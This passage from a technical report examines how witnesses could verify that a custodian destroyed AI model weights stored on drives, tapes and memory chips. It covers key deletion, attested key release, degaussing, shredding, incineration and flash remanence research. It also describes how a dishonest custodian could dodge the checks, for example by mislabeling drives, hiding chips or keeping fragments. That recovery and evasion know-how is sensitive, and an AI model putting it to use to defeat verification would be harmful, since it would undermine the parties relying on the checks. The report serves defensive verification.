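Brož and colleagues' analysis excludes attackers who tamper with the drive, but they note that users have to trust firmware that could secretly leak the key. Meijer and van Gastel replaced the MX300's firmware without the manufacturer's help, which let them read and change anything in the drive's working memory. A custodian could replace a drive's firmware in the same way.

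### Where key deletion helps

SNIA, a storage industry association, describes cryptographic erase as secure and fast, typically taking a few seconds. Chandramouli and Hibbard put it at a fraction of a second. Overwriting a 20 TB hard disk at 200 MB per second takes about 28 hours. An owner who trusts their own staff and drives has a strong case for deleting the key. In a rented cloud, deleting the key may be the only option. Witnesses could record that the cloud provider deleted the keys it held. That record is stronger evidence if the provider generated the keys itself and never gave them to the custodian.

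Deleting the keys also protects drives on their way to the furnace. Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest erasing the key at the user's desk before sending a device away to be sanitized. A thief who then stole a drive from the truck would get only encrypted data. At the example site, this would protect both sides, since neither wants a third party to obtain the weights. The witnesses must finish checking the drives' contents before the key is erased. If the custodian gave them the key for those checks, their copies must be erased too.

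Deleting an encryption key can make data unreadable even on devices that nobody can find. Suppose one of the 500 backup tapes went missing from a warehouse years ago. Nobody can physically destroy it, but if the custodian encrypted it properly and deletes every copy of its key, whoever finds the tape will not be able to read it. This is an advantage over physical destruction, but it depends on the custodian's honesty, which witnesses cannot assume.

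*SAFE* (Swanson and Wei, 2011) argues that encryption alone is not enough to sanitize solid-state drives, and proposes a method that combines the speed of key deletion with evidence an outsider can check. The drive destroys its key, which takes milliseconds, then erases every physical page of its flash memory, which takes minutes, according to slides from a USENIX conference. An inspector can then take the drive apart and check that the chips are blank, rather than rely on the key being gone. This does not show whether anyone copied the weights beforehand.

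### Keys held in witnessed hardware

A custodian who never had access to the key could not have copied it. Before training begins, both sides could install a sealed security module that generates the key internally and has no command for exporting it. Years later, witnesses would watch one small device go into the furnace instead of 12,600. Each side could also supply its own module and combine the two keys, so neither could learn the full key from its own module alone.

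This arrangement would be much better than taking the custodian's word, but the witnesses would have to trust the modules. *Bitcoin Covenants* (2020) considers a similar problem, in which limits on spending digital money depend on whether someone really deleted a key. It calls deletion inside a security module an unsatisfactory black box because users must trust the module's software completely.

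The same work describes an alternative called provable deletion, in which the device fills its whole memory with data it is sent and then computes an answer from that data. A correct answer shows that the device overwrote whatever was there before. For a module with 1 MB of memory, the witnesses could send 1 MB of random numbers, then reveal a new number and ask for a hash of that number followed by all the others. The module can't answer correctly unless it kept the data. But the test fails if the module has 32 bytes of memory that the witnesses don't know about, or if another computer secretly helps it. Melting the module destroys any hidden memory, but neither method can detect whether the key left the module earlier.

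*Accelerating Secure and Verifiable Data Deletion in Cloud Storage* (Li and Ni, 2023) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the underlying data, to show that a cloud provider has stored data in encrypted form. This addresses NIST's condition that the data be encrypted. For key deletion, the method relies on SGX, a protected area inside Intel processors, so the user still has to trust that the processor works as designed.

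Running the model creates a bigger problem because AI chips compute with decrypted weights, so the key or the weights must leave the module whenever a server loads the model. A custodian who controls the server could copy the decrypted weights and would then no longer need the key.

Attested key release is meant to prevent this. In 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside hardware-isolated environments, released a standard for it called Weight Custody Manifest, described in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. A server that needs the weights requests a single-use number from a key broker. The server's processor, and its AI chip if required, then produce an attestation, a signed statement that ties the number to a measurement of the running software and to a key for the transfer. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, that the certificates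 behind them have not been revoked, and that the attestation is fresh. It releases the decryption key only if everything matches the conditions that the model's developer approved, and it seals the key so that only that protected software can open it.

OPAQUE designed the standard to protect developers' weights from the customers who receive them. In a verification agreement, the custodian would be in the customer's position, and the witnesses could help set the conditions and oversee the broker. They would need to inspect the approved software to make sure it cannot write the decrypted weights to an ordinary drive, and to test the actual servers. OPAQUE ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers, but the 91 checks in its public test suite use synthetic certificates and do not confirm that any hardware is secure.

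A custodian who extracts a signing key from a chip could make an unprotected computer pass as an approved one. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature cannot show that the key was stolen, and that physical attacks on these chips have been documented. The witnesses would therefore have to guard or seal the servers as well as the key module, and trust that the chip manufacturers have kept their own signing keys secret.

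They would also have to start early. If the custodian trained the model on ordinary servers and stored it unencrypted for even a day, someone could have taken a copy before the modules were installed. At the example site, the weights are already on ordinary drives, disks, tapes and discs, so the witnesses have to verify the destruction of the devices themselves.

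## Destroying hard disks and magnetic tape

The 2,000 hard disks and 500 tapes at the example site store data magnetically. A strong enough magnetic field can erase a disk or tape within seconds, without anyone opening it. But the field leaves no visible trace, and the newest disks resist it, so witnesses need to know what kind of disk they have to judge whether a method will work. The US National Security Agency (NSA) sets separate rules for each kind in its February 2026 manual.

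### How a magnetic field erases data

A hard disk drive contains a stack of platters, as many as ten in the largest models. Each platter is covered with a thin layer of cobalt-chromium-platinum alloy (*How Hard Drive Platters Store Data*, by Rossmann, the founder of a repair company, 2026). The alloy consists of tiny grains that act as magnets, and each can point in either of two opposite directions. To write data, a head flying nanometers above the surface applies a magnetic field that turns the grains in a small patch. To read the data, the head senses how the direction changes from one patch to the next. Tape works in much the same way, with magnetic particles on a long plastic ribbon.

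The grains keep their direction when the power is off, and weak fields do not disturb them. Coercivity is the field strength needed to reverse them, measured in oersteds. A magnet's strength is usually given in gauss, but a field in air has the same value in either unit. A refrigerator magnet produces around 100 gauss, far too little to affect a modern disk.

Manufacturers have raised the coercivity of disks over the years. Smaller grains let them fit more data onto a platter, but ordinary warmth can flip the magnetization of small grains unless the material has a higher coercivity. NSA (2025), in its October list of evaluated degaussers, rates disks made in 1995 or earlier at 2,200 oersteds and those made between 2008 and 2022 at 5,000. Tape has lower ratings. Ratings for LTO (Linear Tape-Open), a common data center format, rise from 1,850 oersteds in the first generation to 3,000 in the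 sixth through eighth.

A degausser produces a magnetic field well above the coercivity of the medium. The field erases the data by magnetizing all the grains in the same direction, which removes the boundaries between the recorded bits. It also erases the marks that a disk drive's heads use to find their position, which usually leaves the drive permanently unusable.

Some degaussers use permanent magnets, while others send a pulse of current through a coil. *Fail-Safe Techniques Erase Magnetic Storage Media* (2006) describes neodymium magnets that the Georgia Tech Research Institute chose for erasing drives beyond recovery. The institute did this work after a US intelligence aircraft was in a mid-air collision off the coast of China and its crew could not erase the sensitive data on board. The institute's researchers also imaged platters with a magnetic force microscope, which maps a surface's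 magnetic field by moving a tiny magnetic tip across it.

A field that is too weak turns only some of the grains. NSA's October list therefore required a degausser to be rated at least as high as the disk. The field's direction also matters, because the grains in older disks point along the surface and those in newer disks point into it. The list had separate degausser ratings for each type. NSA cites advances in disk technology as its reason for no longer evaluating degaussers weaker than 30,000 gauss, six times the 5,000-oersted rating.

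Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that degaussing can also disable a device without erasing its data. A drive that no longer starts may have lost only its position marks or its electronics, so witnesses should not accept its failure to start as proof that the platters are blank.

### NSA's methods for disks and tape

| Device | Methods in NSA's manual |
|---|---|
| Ordinary hard disk | Degauss, then deform the platters; or disintegrate; or incinerate above 670 °C |
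| Hybrid disk | Remove the circuit board and treat it as solid-state storage, then treat the rest as an ordinary disk; or disintegrate the whole drive; or incinerate above 670 °C |
| Heat-assisted disk | Incinerate above 670 °C |
| Magnetic tape | Degauss; or disintegrate to about 2 mm; or incinerate above 650 °C |

The manual gives no reason for the figure of 670 °C, but aluminum, a common platter material, melts at about 660 °C.

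After degaussing an ordinary disk, the owner must also deform its platters by bending or otherwise damaging them so that the drive cannot be used. NSA stresses that deforming the platters does not sanitize a disk on its own. Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for the data erasure company Blancco, reports that NIST's July 2025 draft called degaussing alone a potential destruction technique, but the final version says that it "does not currently constitute a destroy sanitization technique".

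Witnesses can see that a drive with bent platters cannot go back into service, whereas a degaussed drive looks exactly like an untouched one. But nobody can tell from the bend whether the drive was degaussed first.

Owners may use only the degaussers and disintegrators on NSA's lists of evaluated equipment, and recent changes to those lists limit what the manual allows in practice. The October list for hard disks named a single disintegrator, GigaBiter's GB21, which could reduce a drive to pieces of 2 mm or less (NSA, 2025). In the April edition, the table of disintegrators is empty (NSA, 2026). The GB21 is also missing from the table of machines that are out of production but still approved, and the list gives no reason. An owner following NSA's rules would therefore have had no listed machine for disintegrating an ordinary disk.

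NSA (2026) dropped the coercivity ratings from the April edition of its degausser list and instead named the media that the listed machines can erase. These include disks made in 2024 or earlier, except heat-assisted ones, and LTO tapes up to the eighth generation. Owners have to ask NSA's research center about any other media. LTO-9, which went on sale in 2021, is not on the list. If the 500 tapes at the example site are LTO-9, the witnesses should have them cut up or burned unless NSA confirms that a degausser will erase them.

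NSA publishes the lists quarterly, so the two sides should agree in advance which edition applies and what happens if a machine drops off the list before the work is finished.

### Hybrid and heat-assisted drives

A hybrid drive combines magnetic platters with flash memory chips. According to NSA, any laptop disk made after 2005 or enterprise disk made after 2012 may be a hybrid. The flash chips are on the circuit board, and a magnetic field does not erase them, so NSA tells owners to remove the board and destroy it by the methods for solid-state storage. It applies the same methods to magnetic memory chips, despite their name.

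The flash memory in one hybrid drive is too small to hold the example model. But if each of the 2,000 hard disks had 8 GB of flash, the total would be 16 TB, enough for eight copies of the 16-bit weights. Degaussing does not erase flash memory, so witnesses who watched only the degausser would not have verified that any of it was destroyed.

In drives that use heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), the platters themselves are hard to degauss. According to heise online's *Seagate Mozaic 4+*, the drive heats a spot on the platter to more than 400 °C just before writing to it, which reduces the field strength needed. The manufacturer can therefore use a material that a write head could not magnetize at room temperature. A degausser does not heat the platters, so its field would have to overcome the material's full coercivity. Chandramouli and Hibbard caution that existing degaussers may be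 too weak for some of the newer recording technologies.

Incineration avoids this difficulty. These drives write data by heating the platter with a laser, which weakens the grains' magnetism, and a furnace above 670 °C makes the platter much hotter than the laser does. Incineration is the only method NSA's manual gives for these drives, although NSA can add others through its equipment lists.

One reason for large data centers to buy heat-assisted drives is that they need fewer of them to store the same amount of data. Storing an exabyte (a million terabytes) takes 25,000 heat-assisted drives of 40 TB or 42,000 drives of 24 TB, according to *AI Driven Mass Storage Evolution*, a set of slides from the manufacturer Seagate (El Batal and Prohofsky, 2025). *As data grows, Mozaic keeps scaling with it* (Bassani, 2026) reported in March 2026 that very large cloud operators had approved Seagate's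 drives of up to 44 TB for use. Seagate was then the only company mass-producing heat-assisted drives, according to heise online.

NSA has been less consistent about microwave-assisted recording (MAMR), in which microwaves help the head to write. The October 2025 list called for incinerating both MAMR and heat-assisted drives, but the February manual and the April list do not mention MAMR. A cautious witness would still ask for incineration.

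### How much data a fragment holds

Cutting up a platter leaves its magnetic coating in place on the pieces. The amount of data on a piece follows from its size:

data on a fragment = area × density × number of recorded sides

A 2 mm square of platter has an area of 4 mm², and a square inch is about 645 mm². At a density of 1.5 terabits per square inch, each face of the square holds 4 ÷ 645 × 1.5 terabits = 9.3 gigabits, or about 1.2 GB. Platters usually store data on both faces, which doubles the figure to 2.3 GB.

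The density of a real disk can be estimated from its capacity. The drives that El Batal and Prohofsky compare have ten platters each, with 2.4 TB per platter in the 24 TB drive and 4 TB in the heat-assisted one. Suppose the data on each side fills a ring that starts 20 mm from the center and ends 46 mm from it. The area of the ring is π × (46² − 20²), or about 5,390 mm², which gives the following averages:

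| | 24 TB drive | 40 TB heat-assisted drive |
|---|---|---|
| Density per square inch | 1.15 terabits | 1.9 terabits |
| 2 mm square, both sides | 1.8 GB | 3.0 GB |
| 1 mm square, both sides | 0.45 GB | 0.74 GB |
| 0.1 mm square, both sides | 4.5 MB | 7.4 MB |
| 2 mm squares needed for the 4-bit weights | About 280 | About 170 |

These figures include only the user's data. The raw figures are somewhat higher because drives also record error-correcting information. Finer grinding leaves less data on each particle, but even a particle 0.1 mm across could hold the text of several novels.

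Tape stores data far less densely than disk. An LTO-8 cartridge holds 12 TB on 960 meters of half-inch tape, so a 2 mm square holds only about 4 MB. The custodian would need more than 120,000 such squares to reassemble the 4-bit weights. Particle size therefore matters much less for the tapes than for the disks.

Limits on particle size are meant to protect all kinds of secrets, including ones small enough to fit on a single fragment, such as a list of passwords. Model weights are easier to protect. A 2 mm square from the 24 TB drive holds less than 0.1% of the 16-bit weights, which is useless on its own. To recover a working model, the custodian would have to find and read hundreds of particular fragments.

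### The dispute over shredding

The organizations that set the rules disagree about whether 2 mm pieces are small enough. The NSA's manual accepts disintegration for ordinary disks, and its equipment lists define the result as pieces with edges of at most 2 mm. SNIA's *Media Sanitization* warns that a 2 mm square of platter "can contain large amounts of recoverable data", and gives this as the reason the engineers' standard IEEE 2883 no longer approves shredding or pulverizing. Connolly reports that NIST's final guideline keeps the draft's warning against both methods. The IRS, the US tax agency, accepts shredding, pulverizing and disintegration for destroying hard disks.

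Part of the disagreement is about words. The NIST draft defines shredding as cutting or tearing a device into small particles. It defines disintegration, which it does not warn against, as breaking a device down until little or nothing of it is recognizable. Neither definition includes a size, so the same machine could count as a shredder or a disintegrator. SNIA is not quite consistent either, since its summary lists disintegration as a method of destruction but its main text approves only melting and incineration.

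The organizations that warn against shredding are also less independent of one another than they look. Eric Hibbard, who co-wrote NIST's guideline, also presented the IEEE standard in slides that SNIA published. Those slides, *Storage Sanitization* (Hibbard and Geldman, 2022), call shredding and pulverizing obsolete because the particles of today's denser media can retain significant amounts of information. That may well be right, but witnesses shouldn't treat the three organizations' warnings as three separate findings.

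The calculation above shows that the data is still on the fragments as long as the coating survives, and nobody in this dispute denies that. SNIA also calls the data recoverable, which depends on what laboratories can do, but its page cites no experiment in which someone recovered it.

### What laboratories have recovered

Laboratories can read platters that no longer work in their original drives. Tse, Krafft and colleagues (2005), in *Forensic recovery of hard disk data by using the spin-stand imaging technique*, removed disks from failed drives and imaged them on a spin stand, a machine that rotates a bare disk under a separate head. They developed the method for drives with mechanical damage, such as a head crash, that the usual repairs can't fix. Hibbard and Geldman list spin stands among the tools a well-funded adversary might have. But the platter must be able to spin, so the method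 won't work on fragments and probably won't work on a badly bent platter.

A magnetic force microscope can image a disk without spinning it. Kanekal (2013), in *Data Reconstruction from a Hard Disk Drive using Magnetic Force Microscopy*, studied whether such a microscope could recover data from a modern high-density disk. The method cleans up the images, then passes them through a simulation of the circuits that a drive uses to turn magnetic signals into bits. The test drive was specially prepared, which makes recovery easier than it would be from fragments of unknown drives.

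Crumpling a medium does not destroy the data on it either. NIST describes a microscope that uses sensors developed for hard disk drives to map the magnetic fields on mangled tapes and other damaged media, so that investigators can rebuild the original signal. Witnesses at the example site should therefore not accept tape as destroyed if the custodian has merely crushed or tangled it.

None of these works demonstrates the recovery of a file from a shredded modern disk. In the mailing-list thread where Leichter described Google's tracking of disks, Peter Gutmann doubts that such recovery is practical. He rejects a comparison with shredded paper because pieces of paper carry visible markings, while a container of shredded drives might hold ten million nearly identical fragments, all badly damaged. Gutmann, who studied the problem more than 30 years ago, thinks that modern recording methods might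 require a laboratory to physically rebuild the platter before it could get a signal, though he says he isn't sure.

The difficulty would lie in finding the fragments that hold the weights. Suppose a microscope could image a square 0.1 mm across in ten minutes, and software could decode the image perfectly. Imaging both sides of a 2 mm square fragment would take 133 hours. If the custodian knew which 280 fragments held the 4-bit weights, 100 microscopes could image them in about 16 days.

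The custodian would first have to find those fragments. If all 2,000 disks at the site were 24 TB drives, their recorded surfaces would break into about 27 million fragments, and the same 100 microscopes would need some 4,100 years to image them all. But if the custodian kept the debris of one important drive separate, the microscopes could image its roughly 13,500 fragments in about two years. NSA tells owners to sanitize devices in bulk and mix the debris, and for witnesses this mixing matters at least as much as the size of the particles.

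The real time could be much longer or shorter than ten minutes, and a custodian who kept the fragments could wait for better microscopes. A state that had spent billions of dollars on a model might think the attempt worthwhile. NSA says it researches data recovery continuously, but it does not publish the evidence behind each change to its lists.

For ordinary disks, the witnesses can avoid the dispute by requiring the custodian to degauss each drive before shredding it. The manual accepts any hard drive shredder for deforming platters that have already been degaussed. If the degausser worked, the fragments hold no data, whatever their size.

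Disks that a listed degausser cannot erase should go into a furnace. Burning all 2,000 disks and 500 tapes above 670 °C would also spare the witnesses from sorting them. However, incineration uses more energy than shredding, according to SNIA. Hibbard and Geldman add that it can release hazardous materials and prevents the recovery of gold and other valuable materials.

### What the witnesses check

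The witnesses read the label first, because the type of drive determines which methods will work. NSA warns that some hard disks and solid-state drives look identical at first glance and that any hard disk made after 2020 may be heat-assisted. In the United States, the label of a heat-assisted drive must include a laser safety statement that refers to Laser Notice No. 56. In the European Union, it must read "Class 1 consumer laser product EN 50689:2021" in at least one language.

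A custodian who hoped to recover data later could label a heat-assisted drive as an ordinary one, so that it would go through the degausser and keep some or all of its data. When the witnesses check each drive's serial number electronically, they should also read its model number electronically and look it up in the manufacturer's documents. If they still can't tell which type it is, they should send the drive to the furnace. They should also photograph every label before destruction, because NSA has owners remove any markings that show a device's previous use or classification.

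NSA requires a test of the degausser before each session because both types can lose strength. A hard knock or a temperature above 48.9 °C permanently weakens a permanent magnet, and repeated use gradually wears out a pulse degausser. NSA lists handheld devices for measuring the field, and the witnesses should bring their own, since the custodian could have adjusted one to give false readings.

The witnesses should test the degausser again after the last drive. If it fails, they cannot tell when it became too weak, so every drive since the last successful test has to go through a working degausser. This is easier if the drives have not been crushed yet. The witnesses can also send through their own drive of the same model, filled with known data, and have a laboratory examine its platters afterward.

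The NSA requires crushing machines to deform all of a drive's platters within 30 seconds, so one machine would take up to 17 hours to crush 2,000 drives, plus loading time. The witnesses should open some of the crushed drives and count the bent platters, because a badly adjusted machine might damage only the top platters in a stack of ten. They also need a record, by serial number, showing that each drive was degaussed and then crushed.

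For incineration, the witnesses need a continuous record of the furnace's temperature. NSA's manual sets a minimum temperature but no minimum time, and the inside of a densely packed load heats much more slowly than the air around it. The two sides should agree beforehand on how long the load must stay above 670 °C. The witnesses should place their own sensors in the middle of the load, where the drives will be coolest, and check the sensors' accuracy before the furnace closes.

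Afterward the witnesses can look for melted aluminum among the remains. Some platters are glass, which may keep its shape at 670 °C, so an intact-looking disk does not necessarily mean the process failed. The witnesses should have a laboratory check any such disk for a remaining magnetic pattern before they accept the batch.

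## Destroying flash drives and phase-change memory

Flash drives make up 10,000 of the 12,600 devices at the example site. Their chips hold data as electric charge, which a degausser does not remove, and the processor that manages the chips can leave old copies where the user cannot reach them. Witnesses may also find memory modules that look like ordinary working memory but keep their contents without power. The best-known of these probably use phase-change memory, which stores data in the structure of an alloy.

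### How flash memory works

A flash cell is a transistor with a layer that can trap electrons. Buddhanoy (2026), in *Security Vulnerabilities in 3D NAND Flash Memory*, a doctoral dissertation, describes its three basic operations:

- To write, the chip applies a high voltage that pushes electrons through a thin insulator into the layer.
- To read, the chip applies a reference voltage and checks whether the cell conducts. A cell with few trapped electrons conducts and counts as a 1. A cell with many does not conduct and counts as a 0.
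- To erase, the chip applies more than 20 volts to a whole block of cells, which removes the trapped electrons.

The insulator holds the electrons in place when the power is off. Many chips store up to four bits in each cell, and storing four requires distinguishing 16 levels of charge. In 3D flash, manufacturers also stack the cells in layers. One of the chips Buddhanoy tested had 176 layers.

A flash chip writes data in pages of typically 16 kB, but it can erase only entire blocks, each containing hundreds of pages. To change one page in place, it would have to move everything else in the block and then erase the block. The drive's controller, a small processor, avoids this by writing the new version to an empty page and marking the old page as invalid. The old data stays on the chip until the controller erases the block, which controllers delay because erasing is slow and wears out the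 cells.

Manufacturers install more flash than the user can address, a practice called overprovisioning, because controllers need spare room to move data around. Overwriting can miss this spare capacity. Intel notes that it also replaces bad blocks, and that drives for large organizations have especially large amounts of it.

### Flash drives that kept erased data

In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues tested whether the usual ways of erasing hard disks also work on flash. They filled drives with an easily recognized 88-byte pattern that included a sequence number and a checksum. After erasing a drive, they took it apart and read the chips directly, bypassing the controller. Their chip reader cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler one would cost as little as $200.

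The drives had 6% to 25% more flash than their advertised capacity. On a 2 TB drive, this would be 120 to 500 GB of hidden space, and 500 GB is enough for the entire 4-bit version of the example model. When Wei and colleagues saved 1,000 small files on one drive, they found up to 16 old copies of some files on its chips.

The researchers collected 12 drives, eight of which reported supporting a built-in erase command. One of the eight encrypted its data, so they could not check the result. Only four of the other seven erased reliably. The three failures appear to be the ones in the Flash Memory Summit slides. A computer could still open the drive that had falsely reported success and list its files. The three USB drives did not support the command, which matters at the example site if many of the 10,000 flash drives are USB sticks.

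Overwriting the whole drive worked better, but not every time. Two passes were enough for most of the drives, while one drive still held about 1% of its data after 20 passes. Some results depended on the order in which the researchers had originally written the data.

Erasing a single file was far less successful. Wei and colleagues tested methods from government standards and commercial software, and none worked in every case. In the worst cases, about 76% of a file remained on a solid-state drive and 85% on a USB drive. Overwriting the free space on a solid-state drive 100 times still left 79% to 87% of the deleted data. If the custodian deletes the weights file with one of these programs and shows the witnesses an empty folder, most of the model may still be on the chips.

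These drives are about 15 years old. *In Search of Lost Data* (2025) suggests that erasure has become easier because newer solid-state drives reclaim the space of deleted files aggressively. But it also discusses reports of old data on USB drives that were sold as new. Buddhanoy cites an examination of 614 such drives that found recoverable user data on more than 12%, and takes this as a sign that manufacturers widely reuse old chips. A chip can therefore outlast its original drive. If a custodian has replaced the chips in a drive, witnesses may destroy the original case and label while the data survives elsewhere.

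### Data left behind after a block erase

The methods that failed in 2011 mostly failed because they missed some of the cells. Buddhanoy found that data can survive even when the chip erases every cell in a block correctly. Her experiment on one common kind of 3D flash had six steps:

1. She wrote a picture to the chip, storing one bit per cell.
2. She baked the chip at 120 °C for 30 minutes, to imitate about nine months of storage at room temperature.
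3. She erased the block, after which every cell read as 1.
4. She wrote a 0 to every cell.
5. She baked the chip again, at 150 °C for an hour.
6. She read the cells with a shifted reference voltage, and the picture reappeared.

In a nearly new block of a 176-layer chip, she recovered 76.5% of the bits correctly, and about 80% when the first bake lasted 13 hours. Guessing would get about half of them right. The first bake only speeds up aging. Without it, she recovered about 70% of the bits correctly from a chip after four days at 25 °C.

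Buddhanoy attributes the result to positive charge from cells that stored a 1. The charge-trapping layer in these chips runs continuously from cell to cell, and the positive charge slowly drifts sideways through it and collects between cells. Erasing does not remove it. After she writes a 0 everywhere, the positive charge gradually cancels some of the new electrons. The cells that previously stored a 1 therefore lose their charge faster, and the shifted reference voltage reveals the difference.

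In another kind of flash, where each cell has a separate storage layer, she recovered about 70% of the data from worn-out blocks. In one test, she retrieved the picture even after erasing the block and writing random data to it five times.

A copy with 80% of its bits correct would not run as a model. If the errors were random, only about 3% of 16-bit weights (0.8¹⁶) would have every bit right. But a custodian may have stored the same file on many drives. If 15 copies were each 80% correct and their errors were independent, taking the majority value for each bit would leave about 0.4% of the bits wrong. The custodian could also recognize some of the remaining errors, because they would make a weight absurdly large.

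Doing this with real drives is harder. Buddhanoy read raw chips holding unencrypted data, mostly with one bit per cell. She extended the method to two bits per cell, but many drives store three or four, which makes the differences in charge between stored values much smaller. Manufacturers also scramble data before writing it, although she shows how to recover the scrambling key from some chips.

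Still, Buddhanoy's results weaken the case for accepting erased chips as evidence, as the SAFE proposal does, because a chip that reads as blank may contain traces of the old data. She reduced these traces substantially by filling the chip with zeros and baking it before the final erase. That helps an owner who wants to reuse the drive, but witnesses would still have to judge how much was left.

### Why degaussing does not work

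A magnetic field pushes on electrons only when they are moving. The electrons in a flash cell are trapped in place, so a degausser cannot pull them through the insulator.

Degaussing might damage a flash chip indirectly, because a changing magnetic field causes electric currents in metal. Wei and colleagues tested this on seven flash chips with one, two or three bits per cell. They used a degausser that the NSA had evaluated for hard disks, and exposed the chips to a rotating field of 14,000 gauss and an alternating field of 8,000 gauss. All seven chips kept their data.

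Wei and colleagues did not test a field of 30,000 gauss, the NSA's current minimum. A field that strong might break a controller or some of a chip's wiring, but a laboratory could still move intact memory chips to its own reader.

### Grinding and burning flash

The NSA manual allows solid-state storage in general to be disintegrated in a machine approved for that type of device, or incinerated above 500 °C. It does not give a particle size and leaves the details to the agency's equipment lists.

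Particle size matters even more for flash than for hard disks. In August 2026, Kioxia and Sandisk announced a flash technology that stores more than 37 gigabits per square millimeter (Kioxia, 2026). A 2 mm square of this flash would hold 4 × 37 ÷ 8 = 18.5 GB, about six times as much as the same area of the 40 TB heat-assisted disk. The 4-bit version of the example model would fit on 28 of these squares. Even a particle 0.1 mm across could hold 46 MB.

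The real figure can be higher, because manufacturers stack several pieces of silicon, called dies, inside one package. Each die can be thinner than a tenth of a millimeter, so a stack of 16 may fit inside a 2 mm particle. If all 16 stayed together, the particle could hold 296 GB, and two such particles could hold the 4-bit weights.

Reading such a particle would be very hard. A flash chip needs its own circuits to select a cell and sense its charge, and cutting the die separates many cells from those circuits. A laboratory would have to reach cells buried under more than a hundred layers and measure tiny differences in charge without disturbing them. As with shredded disks, data on the fragments is not necessarily recoverable. But Buddhanoy warns that the particles must get smaller as flash gets denser, that the required size is becoming impractical, and that the hard material wears out the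 grinders.

The witnesses also need to account for every chip. Wei and colleagues found that some drives put the odd bytes of a file on one chip and the even bytes on another. In a common 16-bit number format, the upper byte of each weight contains the sign, the exponent and the first two bits of the fraction, which together form a number in a standard 8-bit format for running models. A custodian who removed only the chips with the upper bytes could have a complete, though less precise, copy of the model. When the witnesses open some drives to compare the parts with the manufacturer's records, they should also count the chips.

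Heat removes the charge itself. Buddhanoy estimates aging with the Arrhenius formula, which gives the factor by which a higher temperature speeds up a process:

speed-up = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T₁ − 1 ÷ T₂)]

E is the energy needed for the process, which she takes to be 1 electronvolt, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T₁ and T₂ are the lower and higher temperatures in kelvins. Between 25 °C and 500 °C, the factor is about 24 billion, so one second at 500 °C would correspond to roughly 770 years at room temperature. The formula is only a rough guide at temperatures this far above those she tested, but it suggests that a chip would lose its charge very quickly once its inside reached 500 °C. At 150 °C, an hour corresponds to only about 11 years, so a chip in good condition might keep its data.

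### How phase-change memory works

A phase-change cell contains a small amount of an alloy with two solid forms. In the amorphous form, the atoms are disordered, as in glass, and the alloy has a high electrical resistance. In the crystalline form, the atoms are arranged regularly and the resistance is low. To read the cell, the chip applies a small voltage and measures the current.

Heat switches a cell from one form to the other. PC Perspective, a computer hardware site, gives typical figures. To write a 1, the chip heats the alloy to about 350 °C for around 100 nanoseconds, long enough for crystals to form. To write a 0, it melts the alloy at about 600 °C and then cuts the current. The alloy cools too fast for crystals to form and freezes in its glassy state. Rewritable optical discs use closely related alloys but heat them with a laser instead of an electric current.

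Phase-change memory can change a single bit in place, without first erasing a block as flash must, so overwriting is less likely to leave an old version of the data elsewhere. But a controller may still move data to spread wear, and witnesses would have to trust it to overwrite every cell.

The most common alloy, called GST, is made of germanium, antimony and tellurium. Its glassy form crystallizes by itself at around 150 °C, erasing the stored information, according to *Multi-Physics Modeling Of Phase Change Memory Operations in Ge-rich Ge2Sb2Te5 Alloys* (2024). Germanium telluride, a simpler alloy, crystallizes at 185 °C and melts at 723 °C, according to *Phase Transitions in Germanium Telluride Nanoparticle Phase-Change Materials* (2020).

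### What a furnace does to the pattern

If a furnace heats an entire germanium telluride chip evenly but keeps it below 185 °C, most glassy cells stay glassy and the pattern of ones and zeros survives, at least for a while. Above 185 °C, the glassy cells crystallize and the others stay crystalline. Every cell then has a low resistance, so the chip no longer holds the pattern.

Above 723 °C, all the cells melt. They will probably crystallize as the furnace cools, because cooling takes minutes or hours, whereas *Phase change memory technology* (2010) projected that early devices would switch in 20 to 200 nanoseconds. Even if the whole chip froze as glass, the cells would all be in the same state and the pattern would be gone.

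The NSA's 500 °C is well above the crystallization temperature of both alloys but below their melting points, so the heat erases the data by crystallizing the cells. The witnesses should not accept a lower temperature just because GST crystallizes at 150 °C. Manufacturers adjust their alloys and keep the recipes secret, and *Multi-Physics Modeling* describes how adding germanium raises the crystallization temperature. Very small amounts of an alloy can also behave differently from larger ones.

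Traces of the old pattern may remain even when the resistance is uniform. *Phase Transitions in Germanium Telluride Nanoparticle Phase-Change Materials* points out that the resistance falls as soon as one crystalline channel runs through the material, even if the rest is still glassy. A microscope might then distinguish these partly glassy cells from ones that had been fully crystalline all along. Heat can also separate the elements in the alloys, as *Chemical segregation in Ge2Sb2Te5 thin films during in-situ heating* (2020) discusses. None of these works shows that anyone could recover data from such traces, but the possibility is a good reason to hold the chips at 500 °C for some time after they reach it.

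As with hard disks, the witnesses need their own temperature sensors in the middle of the load. For chips, they also need evidence of the temperature inside the package, because the plastic around the alloy slows its heating. A module may be charred on the outside while its alloy is still below 150 °C and its data is intact.

The witnesses could hide melting markers inside empty packages of the same type. An aluminum–silicon alloy that melts at 577 °C would work well, since a melted marker would show that the inside had passed 500 °C with some margin. The marker would not show how long the chip stayed hot, so the witnesses would need the sensors as well.

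Grinding cuts a phase-change chip into fragments but does not change the state of the alloy in them. If the two sides prefer grinding, they need to check that the machine's approval covers the device. The NSA manual does not name phase-change memory, but it defines solid-state storage as devices that store data and have no moving parts. Its general rule therefore applies, and the device must be disintegrated with approved equipment or incinerated above 500 °C.

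### Memory modules that keep their data

Optane was Intel's brand for products based on 3D XPoint, a memory it developed with Micron. The companies first said it was not phase-change memory, but PC Perspective concluded from the available evidence that it was. In *Does phase-change memory ride again with Sandisk?*, Clarke calls this the widespread assumption. Intel ended the business in July 2022 after years of losses.

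Some Optane products looked like ordinary drives, but others were modules that fit into a server's memory slots. Someone clearing out a server could easily mistake these modules for working memory, which loses its contents without power. The largest held 512 GB, enough for the 4-bit version of the example model. Intel's instructions for erasing the modules include a sample output that lists 12 of them. Twelve of the largest modules could hold three copies of the 16-bit weights.

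Intel also offered a mode in which Optane behaves like working memory. In this mode, the module changes its encryption key at every restart, which Intel calls an "illusion of volatility". The encrypted data remains on the chips, and deleting its key has the weaknesses described earlier.

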